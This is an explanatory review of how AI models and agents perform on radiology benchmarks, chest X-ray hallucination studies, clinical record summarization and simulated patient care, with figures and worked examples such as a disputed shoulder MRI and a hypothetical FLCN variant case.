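A slice that includes the nodule may still be ambiguous, because a blood vessel running through the slice also looks like a small bright disc. Radiologists tell the two apart by scrolling up and down to see whether the disc continues. Growth is hard to judge too. A round nodule that grows from 8 to 10 millimeters in diameter nearly doubles in volume, but two flat pictures show only the 2-millimeter change in diameter. If the agent saves the slices as ordinary picture files without copying the pixel spacing, the model can't measure even that change.

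People who try this at home run into the same limits. *Image-only shoulder review*, an anonymous web page that interprets a shoulder MRI from exported picture panels, acknowledges that a radiologist has a better setup, with live scrolling and adjustable windows. An agent could partly make up for this by checking neighboring slices or another window in the raw files, but that depends on the model noticing that something looks doubtful.

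### Radiology's Last Exam

The best-known series of tests on hard cases is Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. The first version, in September 2025, had 50 CT, MRI and X-ray cases. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025) reports those results and an update two months later with the same cases and prompt.

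| Test | Cases | Radiologists | Trainees | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadLE 1, September 2025 | 50 | 83% | 45% | GPT-5, 30% |
| RadLE 1, November 2025 | 50 | 83% | 45% | Gemini 3 Pro, 51% |
| RadLE 2.0, July 2026 | 200 | 988.7 of 2,000 points | – | Claude Fable 5, 758 of 2,000 points |

One case of appendicitis shows the improvement from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 failed to locate the appendix, switched between two forms of intussusception (in which one piece of bowel slides into another), considered Crohn disease and gave a wrong final answer. Gemini 3 Pro found the appendix, described its swollen wall and the inflamed fat around it, and ruled out five similar conditions before correctly diagnosing appendicitis.

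The lead over trainees was small: 51% against 45% is a difference of three cases out of 50, and the margin of error on a score near 50% is about 14 points either way. Datta and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 Pro three times through its programming interface, with more reasoning, and it scored 29.5, 26 and 30 out of 50. The average, 57%, is better evidence of an advantage over trainees, but it is still far below the radiologists' score. The lab chose these cases because radiologists struggle with them, so none of the percentages are estimates of accuracy on routine scans.

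RadLE 2.0 has four times as many cases and was used to test 16 models. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, nearly matching the radiologists. On the main score, which takes confidence into account, Claude Fable 5 scored highest among the models but 230 points below the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at identifying which cases to hand over to a human.

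The lab plans to keep adding models. OpenAI's leading entry in the July results was GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which came before GPT-6 Astra. The jump from 30% to 51% in two months of 2025 is a good reason not to treat the July results as current.

### How confidence scoring works

In RadLE 2.0, a model either gives a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4 or outputs "I don't know". At high confidence, a right answer earns full points and a wrong one loses the same number, while "I don't know" scores zero. The 200 cases carry 2,000 points in total, so each is worth at most 10.

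If a right answer gains c points, a wrong one loses c, and the chance of being right is p, the average result of answering is:

expected points = p × c − (1 − p) × c = c × (2p − 1)

If a model gains 10 points for each case it gets right and loses 10 for each it gets wrong, answering raises its score on average only when its chance of being right is above 50%. It gains an average of 4 points per case at a 70% chance and loses 4 at a 30% chance. A model that can't estimate this chance accurately will keep answering when it should stop.

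Consider two imaginary models that always answer at full confidence when they answer at all:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 110 | 90 | 0 | 55% | 1,100 − 900 = 200 |
| Model B | 90 | 20 | 90 | 45% | 900 − 200 = 700 |

Model A makes more correct diagnoses but scores 500 points lower. If 60 of its answers were guesses with a 25% chance of being right, declining those cases would have removed 15 right answers and 45 wrong ones. Its accuracy would have fallen to 47.5%, but its score would have risen to 500. The Decoder reports that several real models would have scored much better by declining more cases, especially open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and models trained for medicine. Both kinds answered nearly every case and were often wrong.

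Developers have had little reason to fix this. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that benchmarks with no penalty for wrong answers reward guessing, because a guess never scores lower than "I don't know".

The RadLE rule has its own weakness, because it rewards overconfidence. For any p above one half, the expected score is highest when c is as large as possible, so a model with a 55% chance of being right scores best by stating full confidence. The rule rewards abstaining at the right times, but not distinguishing a 55% chance from a 95% chance. A Brier score rewards both accuracy and calibration, because its penalty is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the scale is set so that stating 50% scores zero, a model with a true 55% chance loses 0.20 points on average by stating 100%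 and gains a tiny amount by stating 55%. *RadRef* (2026) applies a Brier score to written radiology reports, with zero for any finding that the report leaves out.

The one-half threshold is also right only if a wrong diagnosis does as much harm as a correct one does good. If it does four times as much, the model should answer only when p is above 4/5. The right threshold is probably lower for a broken toe than for a mass in the pancreas, so a hospital would have to set its own threshold for each use.

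All of this depends on the model's confidence being informative. It should be calibrated, so that about 80% of answers given at 80% confidence are right. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* explains that confidence must also separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives 60% confidence for every case and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which cases to pass on. Models usually overstate their confidence when asked for it in words.

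Some developers calculate confidence from the model's internal workings instead. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the company behind a specialist radiology model, describes a confidence label of high, medium or low based partly on how widely the model's attention is spread as it finishes its answer. Attention can be concentrated on the wrong thing, so the label needs testing against known diagnoses like any other confidence score. The company also reports that its model was the only one it evaluated to reach the pass standard in a simulation of the FRCR, the British radiologists' exam. The poor RadLE results of medical models may therefore not apply to every specialist system, although this evidence comes from the seller.

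### Findings invented on normal X-rays

A chest X-ray is two-dimensional, so a model can read one without discarding any three-dimensional data, but models still report findings that are not there. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tested six models on 856 chest X-rays, 153 of which had no recorded abnormality. Each model described every image, answered a yes-or-no question about one finding and suggested possible diagnoses. Software compared the answers with labels extracted from the original radiologists' reports.

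| Model | Answers on normal X-rays with an invented finding | Calibration error, all X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 0.113 |
| InternVL2 | 70.8% | – |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 69.3% | 0.282 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.0% | 0.411 |
| Qwen2-VL | 43.4% | 0.725 |
| BiomedCLIP | 7.6% | 0.181 |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, where 0 is perfect. Qwen2-VL gave a confidence of 100% for 89% of its answers, and nearly three-quarters of those answers contained an error. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest calibration error but the highest rate of invented findings on normal images, so good average calibration does not ensure that a model is reliable for healthy patients. BiomedCLIP matches images to a fixed list of findings and writes no free text, so it has fewer chances to invent findings.

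These rates probably exaggerate what would happen in a clinic. When someone asks for possible diagnoses from a normal X-ray, a model can hardly comply without speculating, as Wang and Li acknowledge. The image labels came from software that read the reports. Two of the study's own researchers checked the error detection, and they had training in clinical informatics but were not radiologists. The strongest general-purpose models in the test, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, both now have successors.

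Across all the X-rays, GPT-5.1's error rate fell from 86.9% for open descriptions to 29.8% for yes-or-no questions, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 95.7% to 20.8%. These drops may overstate how much narrower questions help, because the correct answer to 79% of the yes-or-no questions was "yes", so a model that always said yes would be wrong only about 21% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash came close to doing that. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on findings that were present and findings that were absent, was 52.7%, and a constant answer would score 50%. GPT-5.1's balanced accuracy was 74.2%.

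The models also tended to report common findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and miss rarer ones. Across the models, the omission rate was 71% for a collapsed lung and 75% for a fracture, though only 21 and 18 images showed these. Requiring several models to agree reduces inventions but increases omissions. When a finding counted if any of the six models mentioned it, the invention rate was 32.9% and the omission rate 12.4%. When at least three had to mention it, inventions fell to 5.4% and omissions rose to 53.0%. Giving more weight to better-calibrated models was a better compromise, with an invention rate of 9.9% and an omission rate of 35.8%.

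Part of the problem may be that models answer from the question and use the image too little. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues tested this on eight open-weight systems in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026). They kept each question the same but replaced the X-ray with one from another patient for whom the correct answer was the opposite. A system that relies on the image should change its answer. LLaVA-Med-7B never did, because it said yes to everything. Four others clearly used the image, but in roughly half of the cases they had first answered correctly, they gave the same answer after the swap, when it was wrong.

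A text-only model that received no X-rays scored 55.3% on all the questions, higher than two of the systems that were given them. On a group of questions where every finding was present, it scored 91.8%. Two radiologists read a balanced set of 200 cases and scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50% to 73%. The systems were no more confident in correct answers that depended on the part of the image radiologists had marked as showing the finding than in correct answers that did not.

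An even simpler test is to remove the image or replace it with an unrelated one. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with a photograph of a cat, Gemma-4-26B usually declined to answer, often because "there is no chest". Other models still answered "no". In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), most of the models tested did not reliably abstain when the breast image was blank, missing or unrelated. MedGemma never chose "none of the above" when asked to rate suspicion of cancer from an unrelated photograph. A harness can detect a missing image with a few lines of code, so developers shouldn't rely on the model to do it.

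Stronger models do use images, but they are less accurate on questions that include them. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models the January 2026 Spanish exams for specialist training in health professions. The top score was 94.8%. Compared with text-only questions, the odds of a correct answer were about a third as high on questions with an image, and about a ninth as high when the researchers withheld the image. A model that got 95% of text-only questions right would get about 86% of image questions right with the image and 68% without it, so a strong model can still answer many of them without seeing the image.

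### Is the weakness in seeing or in reasoning?

More recent tests outside medicine suggest that the newest models still have trouble with visual perception. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. The researchers looked for questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the 73% applies only to this set of questions.

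The results on consistency may matter more for scans. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right repeatedly on a question and three close variants of it, the average fell to 85.8%. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) attributes the best result, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. Reading a scan involves many small visual judgments. If each of 20 judgments had a 97% chance of being right and the errors were independent, the chance of getting all 20 right would be about 54%. Real errors are not independent and many would be harmless, but a high score on single pictures is still weaker evidence of accuracy on a whole study than it seems.

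*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar pattern in 8,573 failures by 24 models: 53% were due to perception, 41% to failure to infer something the picture did not directly show, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed about 62% of the counting questions in each of three attempts. That figure excludes GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers added later and which ranked first in 11 of 21 visual abilities. Counting is a routine part of radiology, for instance when a doctor wants to know whether a patient has three liver tumors or five.

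Models match or beat people at some visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgment in scenes where something moves, GPT-6 Astra scored 85.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 80.6% on questions about which objects were within a certain distance, while people scored 71.3%. The people and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is approximate. Still, how difficult a person finds something in a scan is not a reliable guide to whether a model will get it right.

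### A disputed shoulder scan

In June 2026, Antoine Finkelstein, a software developer who co-founded Hunter.io, tried an AI agent on an MRI of his right shoulder, which had hurt for a few weeks. HotHardware's *Claude AI Reviewed An MRI And Challenged A Doctor's Diagnosis* describes the case. The clinic's radiologist reported a Grade III partial-thickness tear of the subscapularis, a tendon at the front of the shoulder, and the clinic proposed to start treatment the same day. Finkelstein was skeptical and asked GPT 5.5 Pro about the plan. Its answer cast doubt on two of the treatments, shockwave therapy and a homeopathic injection.

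He then gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the full 266 megabytes of DICOM files and the prompt "right shoulder pain for 2 to 3 weeks". The agent used Claude Opus 4.8. According to TinyFish's *Someone Pointed Claude Code at Their MRI. It Disagreed With Their Doctor*, it had permission to install software but no extra medical training. After about an hour, it reported that the tendon looked intact.

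Finkelstein next set up what he called an arbitration. He gave Opus the radiologist's report and notes from his conversations with GPT 5.5 Pro. To limit bias, Opus had several copies of itself (subagents) work on parts of the problem. It again found no tear, only mild tendon degeneration (tendinosis), and its stated confidence was moderate to high.

No independent reading settled who was right. The arbitration could not settle it because the model acting as judge had also produced one of the competing answers. Subagents that run on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, even if each starts without the others' conclusions. The notes from GPT 5.5 Pro may also have biased the result. Its doubts about the treatments had no bearing on whether the tendon was torn, but they could make the clinic seem less reliable. The stated confidence is weak evidence without a record of how often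 Opus 4.8 is right about shoulder MRIs when it expresses that much confidence.

In this episode, a general-purpose agent went from raw files to a detailed report in about an hour with almost no instructions. A single case with no confirmed answer can't show how accurate such reports are, and people are more likely to write about an AI that contradicts their doctor than one that agrees. A second radiologist who specialized in joints could have provided a fairer check by reading the complete scan without seeing either opinion. If the shoulder had later needed keyhole surgery, the surgeon could have looked at the tendon directly.

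Even a definite answer about the tear would not have explained the pain. Helsinki University Hospital describes a study of 602 randomly selected Finns aged 41 to 76, in which nearly 99% had at least one abnormality on a shoulder MRI. Of those with an abnormality, 62% had a partial tear.

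## How an agent joins the clinical history to scans and genes

Facts in the written history, such as when the symptoms began, help determine whether a torn tendon explains a patient's pain or a variant explains a disease. An agent has to find those facts before it can connect the history with the scans and genes.

### Collecting the record and putting it in order

ChatEHR, a system that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record, shows how much work it takes to assemble that record. Stanford Medicine opened it to about 7,000 clinicians in September 2025. According to *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026), most of the data arrive in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records, but referral records and organ transplant information arrive in other formats that the software has to handle separately. More than half of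 the sessions drew on records from outside Stanford. For complex patients, assembling the record took over 95% of the response time.

Waiting for outside records can help clinicians reach a diagnosis. In one case, pathologists had run almost 70 stains on a lymph node biopsy and still could not identify the type of cancer. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis of sarcomatoid squamous cell carcinoma from another institution. A skin pathology specialist then reviewed the case, and the team reached a definite diagnosis. A pilot user volunteered this story, so it does not show how often this happens.

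The agent next builds a timeline. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a method for psychiatric records, a model first splits each discharge summary into single events. It is instructed to keep repeated mentions, preserve negations and leave apparent errors as they are. Leaving errors in place matters because silently correcting a date would hide from later readers that two notes disagreed.

Models still make mistakes about time. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* tested summaries of phone calls about heart attack patients. Two of 31 summaries put events in the wrong order, and several listed a drug as given when the doctor had only considered it or got it ready.

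Doctors often start a note by copying the previous one, so a single mistake may appear in forty notes and look well established. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) removed duplicates and kept only the most recent mention of each fact, which prevents a copied statement from counting forty times. For a timeline, though, the first mention is usually more useful, because the latest copy may have been written years after the event.

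Fixed rules can settle some contradictions, for example by trusting the laboratory's own result over a note that quotes it. For the rest, the agent should show both versions with their dates and sources. However, the agent may miss a contradiction. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), models reliably caught errors contained in one short statement but often missed those that required linking sentences or comparing dates. The models also sometimes reversed the meaning of phrases such as "no evidence of".

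Missing documents are an even harder problem. *MedBeads* (2026) points out that a model with only part of the record can still write a coherent answer, so the gap doesn't show. Software can detect that a colonoscopy report is missing if a letter mentions the procedure, but it can't detect a hospital stay that no document mentions.

### Retrieving passages or loading everything

A developer can load as much of the record as the model accepts, or use software to retrieve only the passages that seem relevant to a question. AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, tested a retrieval method that cuts the notes into pieces of 512 tokens and ranks them in two ways. A keyword search looks for words shared with the question, which works well for an unusual drug name. A second search compares meanings,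 so a question about "dyspnea" can find a note about shortness of breath. The software merges the two rankings with this score:

score = 1/(k + keyword rank) + 1/(k + meaning rank)

Here k is a constant, often 60. A piece that ranks tenth in both searches scores 2/70, or about 0.029. A piece that ranks first by keyword and fiftieth by meaning scores 1/61 + 1/110, or about 0.025, so it ranks lower overall. Another model reranks the highest-scoring pieces, and the software sorts them by date before the main model reads them.

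In tests of four models from the Qwen2.5 family, retrieval generally worked better than loading the full record, but it did worse on questions about how a patient's condition had changed over time. This is probably because a trend can depend on many passages that each look unimportant.

Cahoon and colleagues tested newer models on 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient. The questions came from the real notes of 68 Stanford patients, with a median of 400 notes per patient. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and reference answers, and physicians checked them. The main measure was the share of facts in the reference answer that the model's answer included. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 78%, when it read as many recent notes as it could accept. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 73% and GPT 5.4 reached 72%.

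In a sample of answers to 50 questions, the notes supported 99.2% of the models' statements, so omission was a much bigger problem than invention. The 78% figure is probably somewhat too low, because doctors can reasonably differ about what belongs in an answer. Cahoon and colleagues found that comparing models with a single reference answer underestimates them.

Searching by meaning did at least as well as loading recent notes and used 69% fewer tokens. Letting the model run its own searches as an agent brought no further gain. The share of facts Claude Opus 4.7 found that way was 8 percentage points lower than when it read the recent notes.

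*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026), a German study, found a clearer benefit from agents. It used the records of 811 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors treat over many years. The agent ran on an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and answered 469 questions about 100 of the patients. Its answers matched the consensus of specialists 79.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% when the same model read as much of the record as it could take in at once. On the hardest questions, which required applying clinical criteria to several documents, the agent scored 9.4 percentage points higher but was still right only 65.1% of the time.

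The two studies may disagree because the German agent had a library of written procedures for different types of question. Removing the library lowered its score by 3.0 points, while removing any other single component lowered it by at most 0.4. Letting an agent search freely may add little unless specialists have also told it how to work through the question.

Moll and colleagues also found that the agent made errors in 12.2% of answers, close to the 13.6% of questions on which the specialists disagreed with each other. But 58% of the agent's errors were clinically significant, compared with 19% of the disagreements, so the risk can differ greatly even when the rates are similar.

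### How often summaries are wrong in hospitals

Hospitals have begun to measure errors in the AI summaries that their doctors use or test.

| Study | Tool and model | Period | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | ChatEHR, with the model chosen partly by record length | September to December 2025 | 0.73 inventions and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary, in 719 summaries |
| Stanford discharge pilot | MedAgentBrief, Gemini 2.5 Pro | August to October 2025 | Omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and inventions in 2% of 100 summaries |
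| UC San Diego test | Epic's summary tool, GPT-4 | August to September 2024 | 46 comments on missing information and 5 on inventions, in feedback on 147 summaries |

In the ChatEHR evaluation, an inaccuracy is a statement that contradicts the record, and an invention is a statement that nothing in the record supports. Half of the summaries had at most one such statement, so a smaller number must have had many. In the earlier pilot, typical errors included confused laboratory values, events in the wrong order and a lung investigation described as a heart investigation. The evaluation checks only the statements in a summary, so it can't detect omissions.

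The second row describes a tool that drafted discharge summaries at a 24-bed unit. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes one summary that mentioned a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course. The oral drug was meant to prevent an infection related to another condition. The physician rated the omission as likely to cause moderate harm, though independent reviewers saw no risk. Stanford turned the tool off in April 2026, before its record supplier introduced a similar one.

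Doctors reported inventions in 2% of MedAgentBrief summaries, while software counted an average of 0.73 per ChatEHR summary. Part of this large gap probably reflects how the inventions were counted. The doctors were busy and reported only the errors they noticed, so they probably missed some. The software compared every statement with source text and may have counted true statements whose source it failed to retrieve. The tools also did different jobs.

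*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports the San Diego results. That tool accepted only 8,192 tokens, and 27 comments were complaints about this or similar technical limits. The token limit does not explain some omissions, because the missing fact was in a note that the model had processed. One summary also described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as moderate when the cardiologist had written "severe".

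Error rates look much lower when counted per sentence. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites Asgari and colleagues' study of 12,999 sentences in model-written clinical notes, which found a rate of 1.47% for inventions and 3.45% for omissions. Of the inventions, 44% could have affected diagnosis or treatment. At a rate of 1.47%, a 50-sentence document would contain about 0.7 inventions, similar to the ChatEHR figure.

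The fairest comparison for an AI summary is one written by a doctor. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) had residents edit AI-written and doctor-written summaries for 100 admissions at NYU Langone. Senior physicians then judged the AI versions more complete, but found more invented details in them. Doctors' summaries therefore also omit information, and may omit more than an AI's.

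Rewriting a long clinical note in chunks can reduce omissions. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), one set of rewritten long notes kept 31% of the facts when the model rewrote each note all at once, and 79% when it rewrote each note in chunks. The share of facts in the rewritten notes that were correct fell slightly, from 90% to 87%.

### One model for everything, or separate tools

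A developer can combine the history with scans and genes by giving all the data to one multimodal model, or by having a language model call separate programs and combine their results. A single model can re-examine an image using clues from the notes. For example, if an old letter mentions a collapsed lung, the model can check the CT again for cysts it first overlooked. A separate program built only to find tumors would not report those cysts.

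*Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) shows that a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, managed four simulated acute cases by interpreting text, sound and images as each case unfolded. The cases did not include a genome or a long patient record.

Cross-checking is useful only if the checks are independent. A model that has read "pneumonia" in a note may be more likely to report pneumonia on the X-ray, and the apparent agreement then adds no evidence. This is a realistic worry because some models in the image-swapping tests described earlier kept their answer when the X-ray changed. One precaution is to have the model describe the image before it sees the notes.

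The main argument for separate tools is that a laboratory can test each one against known answers and replace it without changing the rest. A doctor can also inspect each result. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (Bani, 2026) reviews programs that predict genetic features of a tumor from ordinary microscope slides. The best are accurate enough for deciding which patients should have a confirmatory test first. But accuracy often falls when a program is used with a new laboratory, scanner or staining method, so each hospital has to test it locally.

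A tool that works well alone can still fail when an agent combines it with other tools. The agent may send it the wrong scan, or treat a rough estimate as exact. Fan and colleagues warn that the final explanation can hide uncertainty that arose several steps earlier. For example, if a program returns a tumor volume of 14 milliliters with no margin of error, the language model can't tell from that output how precise the measurement is.

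Many systems will probably mix the two designs. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Precision oncology*, describe a method for scoring the cancer risk of ovarian masses. A language model picks out the features from a radiology report, and fixed code calculates the score. This was more accurate than leaving the whole task to the model. Variant files are so large that there is little choice of design for genomes. Either design is possible for scans, but the two have not been compared on them. A fair trial would give both designs the same patients and data.

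### The oncology agent of Ferber and colleagues

The best-known example of the tool-calling design is a cancer agent built on GPT-4. *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 20 realistic simulated patients, mostly with cancers of the digestive system. Each case included a written description, images and questions about treatment.

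The agent could use GPT-4 Vision to write a report on a CT or MRI image, or MedSAM, a program that outlines structures in medical images, to measure a tumor. Other programs examined microscope slides for mutations in the KRAS and BRAF genes and for microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair that can affect treatment. The agent also had a calculator, web search and OncoKB, a database of cancer mutations. After using these tools, it searched about 6,800 medical documents, including treatment guidelines, and wrote an answer with citations.

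In one case, the agent used MedSAM to outline a tumor on images from two dates, then used the calculator to find that it had grown by a factor of 2.14. In another, a slide-analysis program confirmed a suspected BRAF mutation, and the agent looked up the treatment options in OncoKB. Separate tools can also support cross-checking. When a mutation in a patient's description conflicted with a tool's result, the agent pointed out the discrepancy and recommended another genetic test.

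Four medical experts graded the results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Required tool uses completed | 56 of 64 (87.5%) |
| Correct statements | 223 of 245 (91.0%) |
| Incorrect but not harmful statements | 16 of 245 (6.5%) |
| Potentially harmful statements | 6 of 245 (2.4%) |
| Citations that supported the statement | 194 of 257 (75.5%) |
| Expected points covered by the agent | 95 of 109 (87.2%) |
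| Expected points covered by GPT-4 alone | 30.3% |

The experts graded statements, although the abstract presents the 91.0% as a share of cases. The 22 incorrect or harmful statements average about one per patient. Without tools, GPT-4 could not open the scans or slides, so much of the gap between it and the agent reflects missing information. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether separate tools beat a multimodal model with the same images.

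The test was also easier than hospital work. A radiologist picked the in-house slices the agent saw, and the agent got each tumor's location from the case description before MedSAM measured the tumor. Each history was about a page long, and the agent never searched a raw genome. Ferber and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, which seems right for an early result on 20 invented patients with a model that newer ones have long since replaced.

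Later studies have mostly used more realistic records but left out some of the other data. The myeloma study used real patients' records, with a median of 55 documents each, but its agent worked from text and laboratory values and did not open scans. Open models have also improved. In Ferber and colleagues' tests, Llama-3 70B completed only 39.1% of the required tool uses and Mixtral 8x7B only 7.8%, but by 2026 an open model could run the whole myeloma agent on a hospital's own computers. Other groups have built teams of agents that play different specialists, but Fan and colleagues found no consistent advantage over a strong single model.

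### An invented patient

In a hypothetical case, a 44-year-old woman has a chest CT for a persistent cough. The radiologist's report mentions a few thin-walled cysts low in both lungs and calls them probably incidental. Her genome, sequenced two years earlier for another reason, contains a rare variant of uncertain significance in the FLCN gene. A letter from another hospital records that one of her lungs collapsed without any injury when she was 25.

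None of this would normally cause alarm. Many adults have a lung cyst, everyone has rare genetic variants, and healthy young people sometimes have a collapsed lung.

An agent collects the old letter and adds the collapsed lung to the timeline. It then runs a lung-analysis program on the DICOM files, which finds 14 cysts, most of them near the base of the lungs. Next it searches for genes linked to both lung cysts and collapsed lungs, which gives a short list that includes FLCN. Damaging variants in this gene cause Birt-Hogg-Dubé syndrome, which also raises the risk of kidney cancer. The agent goes back to the variant file and finds the FLCN variant that the laboratory had left unresolved.

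Suppose the variant has 2 points for rarity, 2 for a laboratory experiment and 1 for predicted damage under the ACMG/AMP criteria. Five points correspond to a probability of about 0.81 that the variant is pathogenic. A specific match with the patient's illness adds one point, which raises the probability to about 0.90, enough to classify the variant as likely pathogenic. The cysts and the collapsed lung together count for only that one point, because such cysts make a lung likely to collapse. A careful reviewer might withhold the point until doctors had ruled out lymphangioleiomyomatosis, another disease that causes cysts and collapsed lungs, mainly in women.

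The agent should therefore propose the syndrome as a possibility and suggest how to check it. A dermatologist could look for the small benign bumps it often causes on the face, and a certified laboratory could confirm the variant. If the diagnosis were confirmed, the woman would need regular kidney scans, and her relatives could be tested for the variant.

Now suppose the collapsed lung was her stepbrother's. There is no old letter, and an AI scribe, which drafts notes from recorded visits, listed it as hers. *One note in three* (2026) describes a similar error, in which a deployed scribe's note assigned a grandmother's breast cancer to the patient's mother.

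The false event enters the timeline with a real note as its source. It makes the cysts look more significant, leads the gene search to FLCN and gives the variant its sixth point. The final report cites a real scan, a real variant and real papers. The woman may have years of kidney scans that she doesn't need. Her doctor's next note mentions the collapsed lung, so the next agent finds two notes that agree. Testing the lung program or the variant software would not reveal the error, since both worked correctly.

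A missing document would cause the opposite error. If the collapse was real but the agent never received the letter, it would probably report incidental cysts and an uncertain variant, and nobody would have a reason to look further.

### What published systems leave out

No published study appears to have given one system the raw genome, raw scans and full written history of the same patients, and the closest systems each leave out a large part of this data.

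| System | Genome | Scans | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferber and colleagues | Mutations from the case description or slides | Selected single slices | About one page, simulated |
| Moll and colleagues | No raw genome | Written reports only | Full hospital documents and laboratory values |
| *ClinLens* (2026) | None | Chest X-rays and heart ultrasound | Notes and structured records |
| RareCollab | Variants, plus RNA for some patients | None | Symptoms |
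| Boston Children's study | Variant table that an analyst had filtered | None | Symptom terms, sometimes notes |

*ClinLens*, a test for agents, comes closest to the messiness of a real record. An agent has to match notes, heart tracings and images to the right patient and episode of illness, even though the dates don't line up and some data are missing.

Most systems that read long clinical histories leave out the genome, and most that search genomes leave out the scans. This is partly because researchers often use MIMIC, a large public collection of hospital records with identifying details removed, which contains no genomes. A genome is also much harder to make anonymous than a note. The US Undiagnosed Diseases Network would be a natural place to try combining all three, because it sequences its patients and collects their earlier medical records.

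## How agents compare with doctors in simulated care

Besides reading records, doctors have to question patients, decide which test to order next, choose treatments and recognize when the evidence is good enough to stop. Three studies published in *Nature* and *Science* in 2026 compared agents with doctors on this broader work, and in each the agent did at least as well. All three used simulations, and much of the argument about them concerns how closely those simulations resemble real care.

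### MIRA and the emergency department

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Kather, 2026) presents MIRA, an agent built on GPT-4o that works in a test copy of a hospital record system. The cases come from the MIMIC hospital records of emergency patients with one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. A second model plays the patient and answers from the history doctors recorded at the time.

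MIRA questions this simulated patient, asks for examination findings, and orders laboratory tests, scans, drugs and operations. It has 11 tools and can choose from more than 85,000 orders. For each test, the system returns the earliest result on file, so that the results reflect the patient's condition before treatment. In one published example, MIRA requests a chest CT, receives a report of dense consolidation in the left lung and diagnoses pneumonia. It then admits the patient, continues the usual medicines and adds two antibiotics with exact doses.

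Accounts of the study give different numbers of cases. The full set has 574, including 148 of appendicitis but only 23 of pancreatic cancer. Topol gives 500 in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, which may be rounded. The doctors worked on a subset of 311 cases, and the accuracy figures almost certainly come from that subset. MIRA's 87.8% matches 273 of 311 and the doctors' 78.1% matches 243, while no whole number out of 500 or 574 gives 78.1%. A fourth figure, 933, is the number of cases the researchers checked for leaked answers. It is three times 311, so it probably counts each case once for MIRA and once for each of two groups of doctors.

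| Measure | MIRA | Four board-certified physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, all conditions | 87.8% | 78.1% |
| Correct diagnosis, appendicitis | 100% | 88% |
| Correct diagnosis, pancreatitis | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Blood tests on file that they ordered | 51% | 28% |
| Procedures correctly ordered | 53.5% | 38.3% |

The higher share of blood tests isn't clearly an advantage. It is the proportion of the hospital's tests that were also ordered in the simulation, and Kather's group acknowledges that some of those were routine panels the patient may not have needed. MIRA also ordered substantially fewer scans than the doctors.

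All but one of the 468 drugs that MIRA ordered (99.8%) were right for the condition and safe given the patient's allergies, kidney function and other medicines. This figure covers only the drugs MIRA ordered, so any needed drugs that it failed to prescribe would not affect it.

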